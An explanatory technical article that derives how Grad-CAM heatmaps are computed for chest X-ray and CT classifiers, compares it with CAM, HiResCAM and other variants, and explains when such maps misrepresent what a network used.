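# Grad-CAM heatmaps as explanations of medical image diagnoses by convolutional networks

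## Diagnostic image classifiers and what a heatmap is asked to explain

Grad-CAM, short for gradient-weighted class activation mapping, colours the regions of an image that raised a neural network's score for a particular label. The result is a heatmap, a translucent overlay that usually runs from blue to red. The method dates from 2016 and came out of research on everyday photographs. In medicine, the image may be an X-ray, a scan, a photograph of skin or a slide of tissue, and the label is a diagnosis or a finding. Researchers publish these heatmaps to show that a classifier behaves sensibly, and some clinical software displays them to doctors alongside the network's output. The conclusions a doctor can draw from the coloured region depend on what the network computes and what its developers trained it to do.

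### From X-ray to probability

Most of these classifiers are convolutional neural networks (CNNs). A CNN slides small grids of learned numbers, called filters, across the image. At each position, it multiplies the brightness values under the filter by the filter's numbers and adds up the products. The sum is large where the patch resembles the filter's pattern, such as a bright vertical edge. The sums from one filter form a grid called a feature map, or channel. The next layer's filters slide over these feature maps instead of the image, so they respond to combinations of simpler patterns.

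*Densely Connected Convolutional Networks* (Huang, Liu and colleagues, 2016) introduced DenseNet-121, a widely used 121-layer design of this kind. In *CheXpert*, Irvin, Rajpurkar and colleagues (2019) tried several CNN designs on chest X-rays and kept DenseNet-121 because it gave the best results. One of the X-rays they print shows hazy markings in the middle and lower parts of both lungs and an enlarged heart, which together suggest pulmonary oedema (fluid in the lungs) from heart failure. The network takes this X-ray as an image of 320 by 320 pixels.

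The first layer has 64 filters, each seven pixels wide, which move two pixels at a time, halving the grid's width and height. A pooling layer then keeps only the largest value in each small neighbourhood, which halves them again. Four "dense blocks" follow. Within a block, each layer takes in all the feature maps the block has received or produced so far and adds 32 new ones. Between blocks, a transition step halves the number of maps and averages neighbouring cells, which again halves the grid's width and height.

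| Stage | Grid | Feature maps at the end |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | 160 × 160 | 64 |
| Pooling | 80 × 80 | 64 |
| Dense block 1 (6 layers) | 80 × 80 | 256 |
| Dense block 2 (12 layers) | 40 × 40 | 512 |
| Dense block 3 (24 layers) | 20 × 20 | 1,024 |
| Dense block 4 (16 layers) | 10 × 10 | 1,024 |

The final grid has 100 cells, each holding 1,024 numbers, and records position 32 times more coarsely than the X-ray in each direction. A cell spans a tenth of the picture's width, around 4 centimetres on an ordinary chest film. *ChestX-ray8* (Wang, Peng and colleagues, 2017) reprints a sample report of a 2.2 cm nodule, which could fit inside a single cell. The numbers in a cell also depend on much more of the image than the 32-pixel square beneath it, because the network's filters combine values from neighbouring cells.

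The part of the network after this grid is the head. In DenseNet-121 it is short. Global average pooling replaces each of the 1,024 feature maps by its average over the 100 cells, and one linear layer then combines the averages into a class score for each finding:

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{k=1}^{1024} w_{c,k}\, a_k$$

Here $a_k$ is the average of feature map $k$, $w_{c,k}$ is the learned weight that connects it to finding $c$, and $b_c$ is a constant. The class score, or logit, can be any number, positive or negative. A sigmoid function, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$, squeezes it into a probability between 0 and 1. For the X-ray above, Irvin and colleagues report a probability of oedema of 0.824, which corresponds to a class score of about 1.54. (Their figure averages 30 saved versions of the network, so no single version need have produced exactly that score.)

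Grad-CAM also needs the gradient, which is the change in the score per small change in some number inside the network, with everything else held fixed. For example, if the weight from one feature map to oedema is 0.8, raising a single cell of that map by 0.1 raises the map's average by 0.001 and the score by 0.0008. Dividing 0.0008 by 0.1 gives a gradient of 0.008, which is the weight divided by the 100 cells. With a longer head, the gradient can differ from cell to cell and from patient to patient. The software computes it by working backwards through the layers, using the same procedure that trains the network. In either case, the gradient describes the effect of a small change, and it may poorly predict the effect of a much larger one, such as wiping out a whole region of the lung.

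### Training without locations

All the filters and weights come from training. For each X-ray in the training set, a loss function compares the network's probability with the recorded label $y$, which is 1 if the finding is present and 0 if it is absent:

$$L = -\left[\,y \log p + (1-y)\log(1-p)\,\right]$$

If the network assigns oedema a probability of 0.824, the loss is 0.19 when the label is 1 and 1.74 when it is 0. Training adjusts the network in small steps to reduce the total loss. The loss formula has no term for position in the image. If a network learns to respond to the fluid itself, that is because doing so lowered the loss, and responding to any other feature that correlates with the label would lower it too.

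The labels cover whole images because marking regions is slow, expert work, and the collections contain hundreds of thousands of images. Most developers get the labels by running software over the reports radiologists wrote at the time, instead of having a radiologist label the images afresh. In an example from Irvin and colleagues, a report describes a diffuse pattern in the lungs, possibly due to an atypical infection, no consolidation, and old fractures of the right ribs. Their program outputs a 1 for lung opacity, a 0 for consolidation, a "u" for uncertain under pneumonia, and a 1 for fracture, without recording which side the fractures are on.

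Three public collections supply much of the chest X-ray research:

- ChestX-ray14, from the US National Institutes of Health, holds 112,120 frontal images of 30,805 patients, with labels for 14 findings that Wang and colleagues mined from reports.
- CheXpert, from Stanford Hospital, holds 224,316 images of 65,240 patients. Its 14 report-mined labels each read positive, negative or uncertain, and radiologists labelled small validation and test sets by looking at the images.
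- VinDr-CXR, which Nguyen, Lam and colleagues (2020), in *VinDr-CXR*, assembled from two hospitals in Hanoi, holds 18,000 images. Seventeen radiologists drew rectangles around 22 kinds of abnormality and also gave six labels to the image as a whole.

ChestX-ray14 gives locations for a small number of its images. Wang and colleagues describe hand-drawn boxes on 983 images, but Qiu (2026), in *Rethinking weakly supervised localization on chest radiographs*, counts 984 boxes on 880 images in the released file. Wang and colleagues used the boxes only to test where their heatmaps fell, not for training. *Artificial intelligence for chest radiography*, a 2026 overview, explains that a developer with a collection like VinDr-CXR can instead train a detector, a network that outputs boxes. Heatmaps provide locations for classifiers trained without such boxes. Qiu describes a clinical need for locations,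 since a reader given only a probability cannot check the model against the image.

Mined labels also contain errors. Wang and colleagues tested the first version of their software on reports annotated by hand. About 90 percent of the findings it reported were correct, and it caught about 91 percent of those present, but only 40 percent of lung masses. This test measured how well the software read reports. The labels appear to match the images less well. Qiu cites a radiologist's review of about 700 images from ChestX-ray14 and another collection, in which the share of positive labels supported by the image was mostly 10 to 30 percentage points below the documented figure. Developers must also decide how to handle uncertain labels. In CheXpert's training set, 12.8 percent of studies have an uncertain label for consolidation, nearly twice the 6.8 percent with a positive one.

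### Three claims in one picture

When a heatmap shows a warm patch over the lower lungs next to the words "oedema, 0.82", a viewer may infer that the network used this region to reach its score, and that the output would change if the region changed. Most viewers will also infer that the patient has oedema there.

A network can use a region even when removing that region would not change the diagnosis. Suppose that the left lung contributed 0.5 of the oedema score of 1.54. Clearing the left lung would lower the score to 1.04 and the probability to 0.74, which is still above a cut-off of 0.5, so the diagnosis would stand. Painting a grey square over a region the network did not use may also shift the output, simply because no training image contained a grey square. Innani, You and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology*, warn that blocking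 out a patch of a tissue slide with solid colour creates something that is not tissue and distorts the result.

The claim about disease can be false even when both claims about the network are true. In *CheXNet*, Rajpurkar, Irvin and colleagues (2017) trained a DenseNet-121 on ChestX-ray14 and printed maps made with CAM, the forerunner of Grad-CAM. One map shows a patient with a collapsed right lung and a chest tube, and according to the caption, the model detected the abnormal lung. But doctors insert chest tubes to treat collapsed lungs, so a tube predicts the label, and it lies on the same side of the chest as the collapse. A coarse warm patch there is consistent with a network that responds to the lung, the tube, or both.

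Another caption in the same paper describes the model as detecting disease in two lobes of a patient with pneumonia "to arrive at the pneumonia diagnosis". The evidence was a heatmap and a radiologist's knowledge of where the pneumonia was. Their agreement supports the claim that the heatmap highlighted the diseased areas, but showing that the model used those areas to reach its diagnosis requires a different kind of evidence.

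The literature calls the two kinds of evidence faithfulness and plausibility. Faithfulness is how far a heatmap reflects what the network computed, and plausibility is how far it agrees with where an expert would look. Durak, Akinci D'Antonoli, Bagci and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review for radiologists, point out that a map can have either property without the other. If a network relies on a scanner artefact and the map highlights the artefact, the map is faithful but implausible, and a doctor learns something useful from it. They worry more about the opposite case, where a map lands on the lesion but reflects little of what the network learned. A doctor can't tell such a map from a good one by looking at it.

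Innani and colleagues make much the same distinction for pathology, using different terms. "Causal validity" refers to whether a highlighted feature influences the prediction, which an experimenter can check by covering the feature and running the network again. "Causability" refers to whether the explanation gives a pathologist a useful and clinically meaningful understanding. They consider both necessary for clinical trust.

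A plausible map can also be wrong about the patient, because plausibility measures agreement with people, who may disagree with each other. Two radiologists who read the oedema X-ray independently had classed it as negative or unlikely for oedema, so a map that matched where they saw disease would have been wrong.

Papers still differ in how much they take a Grad-CAM map to prove. *A computationally frugal, open-source chest CT foundation model for thoracic disease detection* (2026) treats maps that fall on lung tumours as validation of what the model bases its predictions on, which conflates where a map falls with what the model uses. *Hierarchical Multimodal Fusion of Multi-Sequence MRI and Clinical Metadata*, a 2026 study of shoulder tendon tears, uses its maps only as qualitative checks and bases its findings on test results for each patient.

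### How common the maps are

Grad-CAM is usually the first choice in medical imaging papers that offer an explanation. *Capsule Neural Networks with Bayesian Optimization for Pediatric Pneumonia Detection*, a paper from October 2025, calls it the de facto standard for medical images, and reviews from 2026 mostly support this. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) for 3D Medical Imaging* found Grad-CAM or a close relative in 21 of 32 studies. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging* counted 76 uses of an explanation method, of which 36 were Grad-CAM and nine were attention maps, the next most common. Qiu describes CAM and Grad-CAM as the default for chest X-rays.

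The share looks much smaller when the count includes papers that use no explanation method. *A scoping review of AI in the classification of oral cancer* covers 127 studies of mouth photographs, of which 47 used an explanation method and 31 used Grad-CAM. In *A systematic review of machine learning approaches for MRI-based brain tumor analysis*, only 40 of 213 studies used any explanation method.

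*CBAM-Enhanced DenseNet121 for Multi-Class Chest X-Ray Classification with Grad-CAM Explainability* (2026) is a typical application. It computes the heatmap at the network's last convolutional layer, where a 224 by 224 pixel X-ray has been reduced to a 7 by 7 grid. It then smoothly enlarges the map to 224 by 224 pixels and overlays it on the X-ray in rainbow colours at 45 percent opacity. The smooth edges of the coloured region come from this enlargement.

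Far fewer studies evaluate heatmaps than produce them. Durak and colleagues cite a systematic review of diagnostic accuracy studies published between January 2016 and January 2021. Of the 490 radiology studies that used deep learning, 179 included some form of explanation, but only one used a formal measure of the explanation's quality.

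## How Grad-CAM computes a heatmap

Grad-CAM extends an older method, class activation mapping (CAM), which Zhou, Khosla and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Learning Deep Features for Discriminative Localization*. CAM works only for networks with a head like DenseNet-121's, global average pooling and one linear layer, in which a single weight $w_{c,k}$ ties feature map $k$ to class $c$. Multiplying every map by its weight and adding the results cell by cell gives the class activation map:

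$$M_c(i,j) = \sum_k w_{c,k}\, A^k_{ij}$$

Here $A^k_{ij}$ is the value of feature map $k$ in row $i$ and column $j$. Zhou and colleagues enlarged this grid to the size of the photograph and overlaid it. The resulting map depends on the class as well as the image. On a photograph of a domed building, the map for "dome" covered the rounded upper part, and the map for "palace" covered the flat part below it.

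Several popular networks of the time had longer heads, made of fully connected layers in which every output depends on every input. In these networks, no single weight links a feature map to a class. To use CAM on them, Zhou and colleagues cut off the fully connected layers, added a convolutional layer and a pooling head, and retrained the result on 1.3 million photographs. Accuracy usually fell by 1 to 2 percentage points. The drop was larger for a network called AlexNet, whose error rate rose from 42.6 to 51.1 percent. Adding two more convolutional layers brought it down to 44.9 percent. The maps also described the altered network, so they were little help in explaining the original.

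Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) removed this restriction in *Grad-CAM*. CAM takes its weights from the final layer, whereas Grad-CAM computes them from gradients, so it can be used with any CNN without altering or retraining it. The head can have any number of layers, as long as the score changes smoothly enough to have a gradient. The output does not have to be a diagnosis, and Selvaraju and colleagues also made maps for the words of an image caption and for answers to questions about a picture.

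### From class score to coloured overlay

The user first chooses a class, such as oedema. The software runs the X-ray through the network and records that class's score, $s_c$, before any conversion to a probability. The user can choose any class, even one that the network scored low, so a network that scores 14 findings can produce 14 different maps of the same X-ray.

Next, the software works backwards from the score to the last grid of feature maps and computes the gradient of $s_c$ with respect to every cell of every map. For DenseNet-121 this yields 102,400 gradients, one for each of 100 cells in 1,024 maps. It then averages the gradients over the $Z$ cells of each map, which leaves one weight per map:

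$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

A map gets a large positive weight if raising its values slightly would, on average, raise the score for oedema. It gets a negative weight if raising them would lower the score. The software multiplies each map by its weight, adds the maps together, and sets every negative cell of the total to zero:

$$L_c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k A^k\Big)$$

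ReLU (rectified linear unit) keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. CNNs also apply ReLU inside their own layers, so the values in the feature maps are usually zero or positive. A cell of the total can therefore be negative only if some map with a negative weight is active there.

The result is still a small grid, 10 by 10 for DenseNet-121. The software enlarges it smoothly (by bilinear interpolation), rescales the values to between 0 and 1, and converts them to colours. The procedure takes one forward pass through the network and part of a backward pass, so it adds little computation to the diagnosis.

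Selvaraju and colleagues give two reasons for using the last convolutional layer. Later layers respond to more meaningful patterns, such as parts of objects, while early ones respond to edges and textures. The fully connected layers, which come after it, don't keep a spatial grid. When they computed maps for "tiger cat" at successively earlier layers, the maps located the cat progressively worse. However, the last convolutional layer has a coarse grid. Zhou and colleagues had found that their maps located objects better on a finer grid, and had removed some late convolutional layers to get a grid of 14 by 14 cells.

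"Last convolutional layer" is also an imprecise description. In DenseNet-121, the final convolution adds only 32 of the 1,024 feature maps that enter the pooling step, and the heatmap should be computed from all 1,024.

### A worked example

A network small enough to compute by hand has two feature maps of two by two cells, a global-average-pooling head, and weights of 2 and −1 for the chosen class:

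$$A^1 = \begin{bmatrix} 4 & 0 \\ 0 & 0 \end{bmatrix}, \quad A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 2 \end{bmatrix}, \quad w_1 = 2, \quad w_2 = -1$$

Suppose the class is oedema, $A^1$ responds to hazy lung, and $A^2$ responds to clear lung, which counts against the diagnosis. The two maps average 1 and 0.5, so the class score is $b + 2 \times 1 - 1 \times 0.5 = b + 1.5$, where $b$ is the constant bias term.

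The gradient for each cell is the map's weight divided by the number of cells, which is 0.5 throughout $A^1$ and −0.25 throughout $A^2$. These are also the averages, $\alpha_1$ and $\alpha_2$. The weighted sum, before ReLU, is

$$0.5\,A^1 - 0.25\,A^2 = \begin{bmatrix} 2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

The map's four cells add up to 1.5, which equals the class score minus its bias. ReLU then turns the −0.5 into 0, and dividing by the largest value turns the 2 into 1. On the X-ray, the viewer sees a red patch in the upper left that fades into blue.

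### Why the map adds up to the score

The match between the map's total and the score holds for every network with this kind of head. With the averages written out cell by cell, the class score is

$$s_c = b_c + \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij}$$

As in the example, every cell of map $k$ has the same gradient, so averaging changes nothing and $\alpha_k = w_{c,k}/Z$. Adding up the unrectified map over all its cells then gives

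$$\sum_{i,j}\sum_k \alpha_k A^k_{ij} = \sum_k w_{c,k}\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} A^k_{ij} = s_c - b_c$$

For these heads, Grad-CAM before the ReLU is CAM divided by the number of cells, and the division has no effect once the software rescales the map. The 2015 paper contains the same sum, with the bias set to zero. Selvaraju and colleagues proved that Grad-CAM reduces to CAM, and a later version of their paper reports identical localisation errors for the two methods on GoogLeNet, which already had the right head. In *Can saliency maps flag chest radiograph classifier errors at a new hospital?*, Chapagai, Gurtatta and Cambria (2026) checked the equivalence on a DenseNet-121 trained on ChestX-ray14. After they multiplied Grad-CAM by the number of cells (100), the two calculations differed by at most 0.000015 on eight X-rays, on maps with a peak value of 31.25.

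Chapagai and colleagues conclude that such a map spatially rearranges the evidence in the score and does not independently measure the decision. This matters when a doctor reads "oedema, 0.82" and then looks at the heatmap for confirmation. Suppose the score is 1.54 and the bias is −1. The cells of the map must then add up to 2.54, whether or not the patient has oedema. If the network has mistaken something else for fluid, the map will distribute the mistaken score over the image just as it would a correct one. Strong positive cells next to a high score therefore largely repeat the score, although the map also shows where the evidence is located.

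Those positions are cells of the final grid. In the worked example, setting the upper left cell of both feature maps to zero would lower the score by exactly 2, so for this kind of head the unrectified map shows exactly what each cell contributed. But a cell's values also depend on the surrounding image, so painting over the upper left quarter of the X-ray would change other cells too and could lower the score by more or less than 2.

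With a longer head, the sum may not match the score. Selvaraju and colleagues describe $\alpha_k$ as a partial linearisation, meaning that it approximates the rest of the network as a weighted sum. Averaging the gradients can then make the heatmap show evidence in the wrong place. A later variant, HiResCAM, avoids this error.

### What the display leaves out

The doctor sees only the rectified map. Selvaraju and colleagues applied the ReLU to show only features with a positive influence on the chosen class, because they expected negative cells to belong to other objects in the picture. Their test on everyday photographs supports this choice. They drew a box around the highlighted region and compared it with the object's true position, and the error rate rose from 59.65 to 74.98 percent without the ReLU.

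That is a good reason if the aim is to find a cat in a photograph that also contains a dog, but a diagnosis also depends on evidence against the disease. In the worked example, the clear lung in the lower right lowered the score by 0.5, and the ReLU removes this evidence from the heatmap. If the evidence were stronger, with a value of 12 in $A^2$ instead of 2, the lower right cell of the unrectified map would be −3, and the score minus its bias would fall from 1.5 to −1. With a bias of zero, the probability of oedema would drop from 0.82 to 0.27, but the heatmap would stay the same.

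Rescaling discards the overall strength of the evidence. If every activation in the example were ten times weaker, the unrectified map would be

$$\begin{bmatrix} 0.2 & 0 \\ 0 & -0.05 \end{bmatrix}$$

The score minus its bias would be 0.15, and with a bias of zero the probability would be 0.54, close to a coin toss. After the ReLU and division by the largest value, the picture is the same red patch as before. So red marks the strongest evidence within this one map, however weak that evidence is. (If no cell is positive, the ReLU leaves only zeros and there is nothing to rescale.)

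For the same reason, a viewer can't compare colours between patients or between findings. *Normalization Matters in Weakly Supervised Object Localization* (2021) reports that the range of values varies considerably between images. *CAPE* (2024) notes that CAM produces each class's map independently, and proposes a map whose values show absolute contributions, so that a reader can compare classes. For a global-average-pooling head, the raw Grad-CAM values are already in units of the class score, so a colour bar in those units would preserve their magnitudes.

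There is also more than one way to rescale. *Keep CALM and Improve Visual Feature Attribution* (2021) sets out the two in common use:

$$\text{max:}\quad \frac{\max(0, L)}{L_{\max}} \qquad\qquad \text{min-max:}\quad \frac{L - L_{\min}}{L_{\max} - L_{\min}}$$

After a ReLU, dividing by the maximum and min-max rescaling give the same heatmap if at least one cell is zero. They can differ greatly when the evidence is spread over the whole image. Suppose a map has a value of 5 in one cell and 4 in the other three. Dividing by the maximum gives 1 and 0.8, so the heatmap is almost uniform. Min-max rescaling gives 1 and 0, so only one cell is highlighted, although the other three contributed 12 of the 17 units of evidence. Min-max rescaling could therefore make a condition that affects both lungs appear confined to one spot.

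Not all programs called Grad-CAM follow the published steps. Lerma and Lucas (2022), in *Grad-CAM++ is Equivalent to Grad-CAM With Positive Gradients*, found some that compute gradients of the class probability instead of the class score. If the network uses a sigmoid for each finding, as most chest X-ray classifiers do, this multiplies every gradient by the same number, $p(1-p)$, which cancels when the heatmap is rescaled. If the network uses a softmax, which makes the probabilities of competing classes add up to 1, the heatmap can change, because the probability of one class also depends on the scores of the others, so their gradients enter the weights.

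Lerma and Lucas also found programs that set negative gradients to zero before averaging. In the worked example this makes no visible difference, because the evidence for and against oedema lies in different cells. But if one cell contained evidence of +2 from one map and −3 from another, standard Grad-CAM would add them to get −1 and leave the cell blank. With positive gradients only, the cell would keep its +2 and light up. If a paper reports using "Grad-CAM" without naming the software or the settings, readers cannot tell which version produced the heatmap.

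### Guided Grad-CAM and the negated gradient

Selvaraju and colleagues wanted finer detail than a 14 by 14 grid could give, so they combined their map with an older method called Guided Backpropagation. That method carries the gradient back to the pixels and discards negative values at each ReLU layer. It produces crisp outlines of fur, eyes and edges, but the outlines hardly depend on the class. For a photograph of a cat and a dog, the outlines for "tiger cat" and "boxer" were nearly identical.

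Guided Grad-CAM enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the image and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation picture. In a photo of a dog and a cat, the result for "tiger cat" keeps the cat's stripes and removes the dog. Almost all of the information about the class comes from the coarse Grad-CAM map, and guided backpropagation supplies the detail. The class evidence is still no finer than a cell of the final convolutional grid, so a sharp rib edge or vessel inside the highlighted area of a chest X-ray does not mean that the network's evidence for the disease lay along that line.

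The paper also proposes what its authors called counterfactual explanations. The only change is a minus sign in front of the gradient:

$$\alpha_k^{-} = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} -\frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

The remaining steps are the same. Since every weight changes sign, so does every cell of the weighted sum, and the ReLU now keeps exactly the cells that it removed before. In the worked example, the weights become −0.5 and 0.25 and the map becomes

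$$\mathrm{ReLU}\begin{bmatrix} -2 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix} = \begin{bmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0 & 0.5 \end{bmatrix}$$

In this example, the variant highlights the clear lung that counted against oedema. Selvaraju and colleagues write that such regions would make the network change its decision, and that removing their contents would make it more confident in the chosen class. The variant recovers information that a standard heatmap leaves out, but a viewer who sees both maps side by side could be misled. The software scales each map to its own maximum, so evidence of 0.5 against the diagnosis appears as red as evidence of 2 for it.

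Calling the negated map "counterfactual" overstates what it shows. In later work, a counterfactual image is an altered version of the patient's image for which the network gives a different diagnosis, and producing one requires running the network on the altered version. Grad-CAM computes the negated map from the original image alone, so the map is an untested prediction of what would happen if a region were removed. In the toy network, deleting the lower right cell from the final grid does raise the score by 0.5, but deleting the corresponding part of a real X-ray might not raise the score.

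### Other ways to choose the weights

*Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision* (Eshghi, Saadatfar and colleagues, 2026) reviews 57 papers that develop or analyse methods of this family. Most of the methods still build a weighted sum of feature maps, usually followed by a ReLU. They differ mainly in how they choose the weights and which layer the maps come from. Three of these methods often appear alongside Grad-CAM in medical papers.

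Grad-CAM++, from Chattopadhyay, Sarkar and colleagues (2017), replaces the plain average with a weighted sum of the positive gradients, with a separate coefficient for each position, to stop small objects from fading. In their illustration, three feature maps respond to parts of the same object in 15, 4 and 2 cells out of 80, and the gradient is 1 in those cells and 0 elsewhere. Plain averaging therefore gives the maps weights of 15/80, 4/80 and 2/80. But with a global-average-pooling head, the gradient is the same in every cell, active or not, so a map's weight does not shrink with the area it covers. Lerma and Lucas also found that the position coefficients hardly vary in practice. In a typical image they ran from about 0.48 to 0.53, which makes Grad-CAM++ almost the same as Grad-CAM with the negative gradients set to zero.

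Score-CAM (Wang et al., 2019) weights feature maps without using gradients. It enlarges each map to the size of the image, uses it as a mask that dims everything outside the map's active area, and runs the network on the masked image. The higher the resulting class score, the larger the map's weight. Wang and colleagues argue that a gradient describes only the effect of a small change. In one photograph they show, the map with the largest gradient weight raised the score least when they used it as a mask.

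Desai and Ramaswamy (2020), in *Ablation-CAM*, set each feature map to zero in turn and use the relative drop in the class score as that map's weight. With zero bias, the weights in the worked example would be 1.33 and −0.33. The evidence for oedema would then outweigh the evidence against it by eight to one in the resulting map, compared with four to one in the score. *Towards Better Explanations of Class Activation Mapping* (2021) notes more generally that these weights do not add up to the change in score from removing all the maps together.

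Both gradient-free methods are also slower. According to *CF-CAM* (2025), Ablation-CAM needs one forward pass for each feature map plus one for the original image, which comes to 1,025 passes per heatmap for DenseNet-121.

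## Proofs and constructed cases: when the map highlights regions the network did not use

Grad-CAM's averaging of gradients is harmless with a global-average-pooling head, because all cells of a feature map have the same gradient. Other heads take each cell as a separate input and can give the same feature different weights in different places. For example, a network might learn that a pale grey patch raises the pneumonia score in the lung but has no effect over the heart, which is always pale. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) showed that with such a head, Grad-CAM can highlight places that did not raise the score.

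### The averaging flaw

The smallest example has one feature map with two positions, and a head with one weight for each:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 2 | 4 | |
| Head weight (the gradient) | 3 | −1 | |
| Contribution to the score | 6 | −4 | 2 |
| Grad-CAM | 2 | 4 | 6 |

The two gradients average 1, so Grad-CAM multiplies both activations by 1, and the map is brightest at position 2. But position 2 lowered the score, and all the evidence for the diagnosis came from position 1. The map's total of 6 also no longer matches the score.

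Suppose the head weights at two positions are 2 and 0 and the activations are 1 and 3. The positions then contribute 2 and 0 to the score. The gradients average 1, so the Grad-CAM values are 1 and 3, and the map is brightest at position 2, even though changing the activation there would not change the score. If the weights were 3 and −3, the gradients would average zero and the map would be blank, although both positions would affect the score.

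Within one feature map, Grad-CAM can only rescale the pattern of activations or reverse its sign. For a head with one fully connected layer, where $w^k_{ij}$ is the weight for map $k$ at row $i$ and column $j$ and $\bar w^k$ is that map's average weight, the error in each cell is

$$\sum_k \left(\bar w^k - w^k_{ij}\right) A^k_{ij}$$

A real network has hundreds of feature maps, and their errors may cancel or add up. The formula shows that the flaw exists, but its size depends on the network and the image.

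### HiResCAM

Draelos and Carin's alternative, HiResCAM, skips the averaging. It multiplies each gradient by the activation at the same position and then adds up the feature maps:

$$H_c(i,j) = \sum_k \frac{\partial s_c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\, A^k_{ij}$$

In the two examples this gives 6 and −4, and 2 and 0, which are the true contributions. The proof that this always works for a head with one fully connected layer is short. The class score of such a network is

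$$s_c = b_c + \sum_{i,j}\sum_k w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$$

so the gradient at each position is the weight $w^k_{ij}$. Putting that into the definition gives $H_c(i,j) = \sum_k w^k_{ij} A^k_{ij}$, which is exactly the part of the score that comes from cell $(i,j)$. The cells add up to $s_c - b_c$, and setting one cell to zero in every feature map lowers the score by that cell's HiResCAM value.

The proof fails if the head has hidden layers. Suppose the score is $\mathrm{ReLU}(A_1 + A_2 - 5)$ and the activations are 2 and 4. The score is 1 and both gradients are 1, so the HiResCAM values are 2 and 4. Setting either activation to 0 would lower the score from 1 to 0, so the two positions are equally necessary, but one HiResCAM value is twice the other and both exceed the score itself. Draelos and Carin claim no guarantee for such heads, and they knew of no gradient method that had one for every CNN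 and also distinguished between classes.

They also compared HiResCAM and Grad-CAM on everyday photographs, using a DenseNet-121 and a ResNet-34 whose pooling heads they had replaced with one fully connected layer. They measured how far each heatmap was from the locations the network used. HiResCAM's distance was zero for all 20 classes by definition, because for this head HiResCAM defines the locations used. Grad-CAM's average distance ranged from 0.63 to 3.03, which shows that the two maps differ in practice.

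Viewers tended to prefer the Grad-CAM map, even though it was less faithful. The researchers showed crowd workers 250 pairs of heatmaps without naming the methods, and for most classes the workers judged the Grad-CAM map to be larger, smoother and more focused on the named object. For sofas, workers chose Grad-CAM as more focused in 80 percent of answers and HiResCAM in 13 percent. With the ResNet, Grad-CAM also overlapped the outlines of objects slightly better, at 31.8 percent compared with 29.1 percent for HiResCAM.

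*Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection* (2026) describes a similar mismatch in a different field, the detection of manufacturing defects. The Grad-CAM maps looked smooth and plausible, but zeroing a substantial fraction of the highlighted pixels barely changed the prediction. (Zeroed pixels also make an unnatural image, so this test has weaknesses of its own.)

### The wrong organ on chest CT

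The medical evidence for the flaw comes from *Explainable multiple abnormality classification of chest CT volumes* (Draelos and Carin, 2021), which used 36,316 scans. Its network scores each slice of a scan with one fully connected layer and averages the scores over all slices. The averaging only divides every weight by the number of slices, so HiResCAM remains exact.

For three lung findings (ground-glass haze, opacity and aspiration), the HiResCAM paper shows examples in which Grad-CAM highlights the heart or the body wall and HiResCAM highlights the lungs. A doctor reading the Grad-CAM map would conclude that the network had used the wrong part of the body. The paper's hypothesis is that these findings look light grey, so the network relies on feature maps that respond to light grey tissue, and the heart activates those maps more strongly than the lung does. For three other findings, including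 honeycombing of the lung, both methods gave reasonable maps.

It is less clear how often Grad-CAM highlights the wrong organ. The researchers measured how much of the highlighted area fell within the organs where the radiologist's report had located the abnormality. In the network with ordinary training, the share was 20.1 percent for Grad-CAM and 20.7 percent for HiResCAM. In a second network, it was 21.4 percent for Grad-CAM and 27.6 percent for HiResCAM. But the second network was trained with a penalty for HiResCAM values outside the permitted organs, which favours HiResCAM in the comparison. The printed examples also come from this network.

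A highlighted body wall can reflect what the network used. When the ordinarily trained network predicted hardening of the large arteries in an overweight patient, HiResCAM highlighted the fat in the body wall. Excess weight is a risk factor for the disease, so the network may have learned it as a shortcut. A viewer cannot tell from the Grad-CAM map alone whether a bright body wall reflects a shortcut or results from averaging.

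### A network that could not see part of the image

Taimeskhanov, Sicre and Garreau (2024), in *CAM-Based Methods Can See through Walls*, proved a theorem that generalises the example with weights of 2 and 0. Their network has one convolutional layer, a pooling step that keeps the largest value in each neighbourhood, and one linear layer, in which they set every weight applied to the lower half of the grid to zero. The filters and the other weights are random, as they are before training. If the network has more than 20 filters, the expected Grad-CAM value is above zero wherever the image is not completely black, including in the lower half. The theorem's lower bound on this value rises with the brightness of the image at that point.

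"Expected" here means averaged over random networks. In any one of them, the weighted sum at a given position is as likely to be negative as positive. The ReLU sets negative sums to zero and keeps positive ones, so the average is positive. The theorem therefore does not imply that every such network will highlight an unseen region, and it does not cover trained networks.

To test a trained network, the researchers modified VGG-16, a CNN with three fully connected layers after the convolutions. The convolutions produced a final grid of 14 rows, and the researchers fixed at zero all the weights connecting the bottom nine rows to the first fully connected layer. The top five rows still drew on pixels some way below them, so only the bottom 54 of the image's 224 pixel rows, or 24 percent, could not affect the output at all. The modified network still learned to classify photographs. Its top five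 guesses included the correct class for 87.0 percent of validation images, compared with 90.4 percent for the same network without this restriction.

The researchers then built two test sets of 100 images, each with one animal in the visible part and another of the same kind in the unseen strip. In one set, they spliced two photographs together. In the other, an image generator drew one animal on top of another. For each heatmap they calculated the norm (the square root of the sum of squared values) of the unseen strip, as a percentage of the norm of the whole map:

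| Method | Spliced photographs | Generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.7 | 21.6 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 28.8 | 28.5 |
| Score-CAM | 19.9 | 18.5 |
| Ablation-CAM | 21.0 | 20.8 |
| HiResCAM | 0 | 0 |

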